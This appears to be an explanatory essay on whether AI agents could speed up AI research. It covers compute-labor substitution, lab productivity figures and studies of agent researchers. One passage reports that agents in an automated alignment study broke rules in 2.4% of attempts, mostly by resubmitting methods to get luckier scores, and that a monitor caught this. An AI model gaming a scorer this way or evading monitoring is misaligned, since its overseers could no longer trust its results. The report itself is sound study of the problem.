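AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 AI researchers for one year at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's results in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so he thinks AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. He argues that anyone who thinks slower researchers would be a disaster, but faster ones would hardly help, has to explain the difference.

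Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed rather than the number of researchers. Researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so Greenblatt and Lifland count 50 times as many researchers as only about 50<sup>0.3</sup>, or 3.2, times as much labor. If working 50 times as fast gives the full 50 times as much labor, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's research labor. Its researchers are also better on average, so the argument isn't purely about speed.

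The argument also assumes that the AI researchers' ideas vary enough, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggested that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might not match. Wheat given a hundredth of its usual water will mostly die, but a hundred times the usual water won't improve the harvest much. AI companies could be in the same position if they have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt doubts this, because the computing available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers have kept finding uses for it. He also argues that aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we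 do could make the same objection to the idea of working at our speed, and they would be wrong.

Another commenter noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods for using them, because today's methods developed when chips were much scarcer. A laboratory that had always had so few people would have automated more of its work. SlowCorp would therefore do badly partly because the change was sudden, so its performance is a poor guide to how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

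### Researchers and chips

The main objection to a large speedup, a version of Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", is that somebody has to test the ideas, and in AI research that takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models it released.

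How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. Suppose a team wants to find the best of 100 training methods. If careful thought can rule out 95 of them, extra labor saves a lot of compute and the elasticity is high. If only a full-size trial shows whether a method works, more researchers end up waiting for the same chips, and the elasticity is near zero.

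We can apply the standard formula to the three companies, ignoring the differences in ability. If labor and compute matter equally at the start, and the compute stays fixed while the labor grows by a factor L, research speeds up by

S = ((1 + L<sup>r</sup>) / 2)<sup>1/r</sup>, where r = 1 − 1/elasticity.

This becomes the square root of L when the elasticity is exactly 1. With Greenblatt and Lifland's allowances, SlowCorp has about 1/154 of NormalCorp's labor, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's labor.

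| Elasticity | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 154 times slower | No faster |
| 0.5 | 78 times slower | 2 times faster |
| 1 | 12 times slower | 13 times faster |
| 2.58 | 3 times slower | 56 times faster |

The loss and the gain match only when the elasticity is about 1. At 0.5, the companies are in the farmer's position, where slow researchers would be a disaster and fast ones would help only a little. So we can't use the thought experiment to determine whether compute will hold AI researchers back, because its symmetry depends on assuming an elasticity of about 1.

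The example of the aliens is still a good reply to anyone who is certain that we have just reached the point where more labor stops helping. If labor had a weight of 95% instead of half, AutomatedCorp would be 18 times faster even at an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, which suggests a weight much lower than 95%. But as Greenblatt and Lifland point out, companies can't pay for faster people, so spending on salaries may be a poor measure of what speed would be worth.

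### Two estimates that disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the two are easy to substitute for each other. For example, at an elasticity of 2.58, a company would use six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute.

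That first estimate implies that fast AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed number of chips. The second estimate counts experiments near the size of the largest current models, instead of compute. Those models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The second estimate gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

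Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The data are much too weak to show which of the two versions is right.

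The choice strongly affects how plausible an intelligence explosion is. If the elasticity is below 1 and the number of chips stays fixed, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if each discovery makes further discoveries so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would also have set one off. They consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is easier to meet, and they think an explosion is at least possible.

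Commenters on *Slow corporations* also disagreed about whether the experiments have to be large. One doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn such skills. Another replied that a company could deliberately train a smaller final model, so that it had enough compute for many experiments close to that size. If it used a thousandth of the training compute, it would need a little over four years' worth of better methods to make up the difference, but the trade might be worthwhile if its researchers were fast enough.

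The number of chips can also grow. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, and his colleagues modeled how better AI raises income, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues build on this model but expect these economic effects to be slower than those of better methods, because companies have to build factories, data centers and power stations.

More chips would not remove every limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, including some that only people can do. In this model, better technology provides more AI labor per chip and reduces the share of tasks that need a person. Extra copies of an existing agent add labor but don't reduce that share.

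### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. If the figure means that Claude did about 26% of the work, then by Amdahl's law, doing that share instantly would have made the whole only 1.35 times faster.

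Other figures suggest larger gains but are harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the eightfold rise in its code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output from using Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic thinks the true increase is somewhat smaller.

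OpenAI has mostly published figures on how much its researchers use AI. A chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from nearly nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues also quote an OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used for agents' programming work grew a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI must find the agents useful to spend this much on them, but the spending doesn't show how much faster the research went.

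In November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding comes closer to measuring results, but it covers only well-specified tasks, where agents should help most.

### Research that a program can score

Agents do best when a program can score each attempt. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared them with human experts on seven problems in AI engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead after eight hours and scored twice as high after 32. In more recent company tests summarized by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on problems of this kind, but still did poorly at complex debugging.

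In April 2026, Anthropic tested a team of agents on a longer project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They closed 97% of a measured gap in a model's performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At 40 hours each, the researchers had a tenth of the agents' working time, so the result shows what many agents can do together, but not that each agent was better than a person.

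A more detailed study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could find training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception, invented facts and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents.

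For each behavior, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result for the other agents to read. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap to perfect behavior on two tests and none on a third scored zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

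The best methods improved behavior on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents' ideas weren't very varied. For example, 98% of the methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes used the same basic approach.

The human comparison was limited. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviors. They had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test and improve it. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents also had an advantage because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would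 have been with a person who had the tools to run 150 methods too and could decide what to try next.

Copying and low cost helped the agents. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. In a single trial, the agents did worse when they couldn't read one another's results, so sharing them may have helped too.

The agents could also try many methods because each test took only half an hour. The five agents made about 150 attempts, or about 30 each. If each test took a week, 30 tests in a row would take seven months, and faster thinking would hardly shorten that. Chen and colleagues expect slow tests to be a problem with more serious misbehavior, which may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

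People chose the behaviors and the tests, and still had to guard against cheating. A monitor caught the agents breaking the rules in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts became the reported method for any behavior, but the study notes that an agent more determined to cheat might have been harder to catch.

### Research that people have to judge

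Much research has no score to improve, and the researcher has to decide what to ask and what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kapoor and Narayanan, who proposed the normal-technology view, worked on the study.

For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments. It could also start other agents to help. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

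The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

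More speed would hardly have helped, because the two agents didn't use all the resources they had. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then spent days refining what was left.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Thousands of agents might do better if some happened to choose good approaches and a reliable reviewer could pick those out. The AI reviewers haven't shown that they can do this. The agents' own review process never recommended accepting either paper, but both were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one.

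Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have biased them against other approaches. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

Hard-to-judge results are more dangerous in AI safety research, where a wrong answer could lead a company to trust a system it shouldn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

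### Whether faster research sustains itself

For progress in AI to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to meeting this condition. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate that research productivity would have to rise by about 15% for each extra point on the index.

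They estimate the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

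Suppose researchers find a way to train equally good models 10% more efficiently. By the paper's figures, using the same chips to train a better model raises its score by about 0.6 points, which makes research about 5.5% more productive. That eventually leads to another efficiency gain of about 5.5%, then about 3%, and so on. Falling short therefore means that AI still speeds up progress considerably, but the extra gains die out unless companies keep adding people and chips.

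This estimate is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. Engineers probably overestimate their own gains, which would put the true figure below 9%. But the estimate is an average over 16 points, so the figure for the latest models could be much higher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore find no self-sustaining acceleration yet, but don't rule one out in the near future.

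A burst of acceleration could also stop by itself. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and agents make one ten times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 55% of the original, and further work on that process can save at most another five percentage points. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

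*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that help pick apples. The robots can reach the low-hanging fruit, meaning research improvements that are easy to find. More robots of the same height would clear the lower branches sooner, but somebody would still have to reach the top of the tree. Better models are like taller robots, so the easy improvements matter most if they help researchers build better models before the low fruit runs out.

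AI companies could test much of this directly. They could give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing and compare their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest saving money by using AI labor instead of human researchers. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper still.
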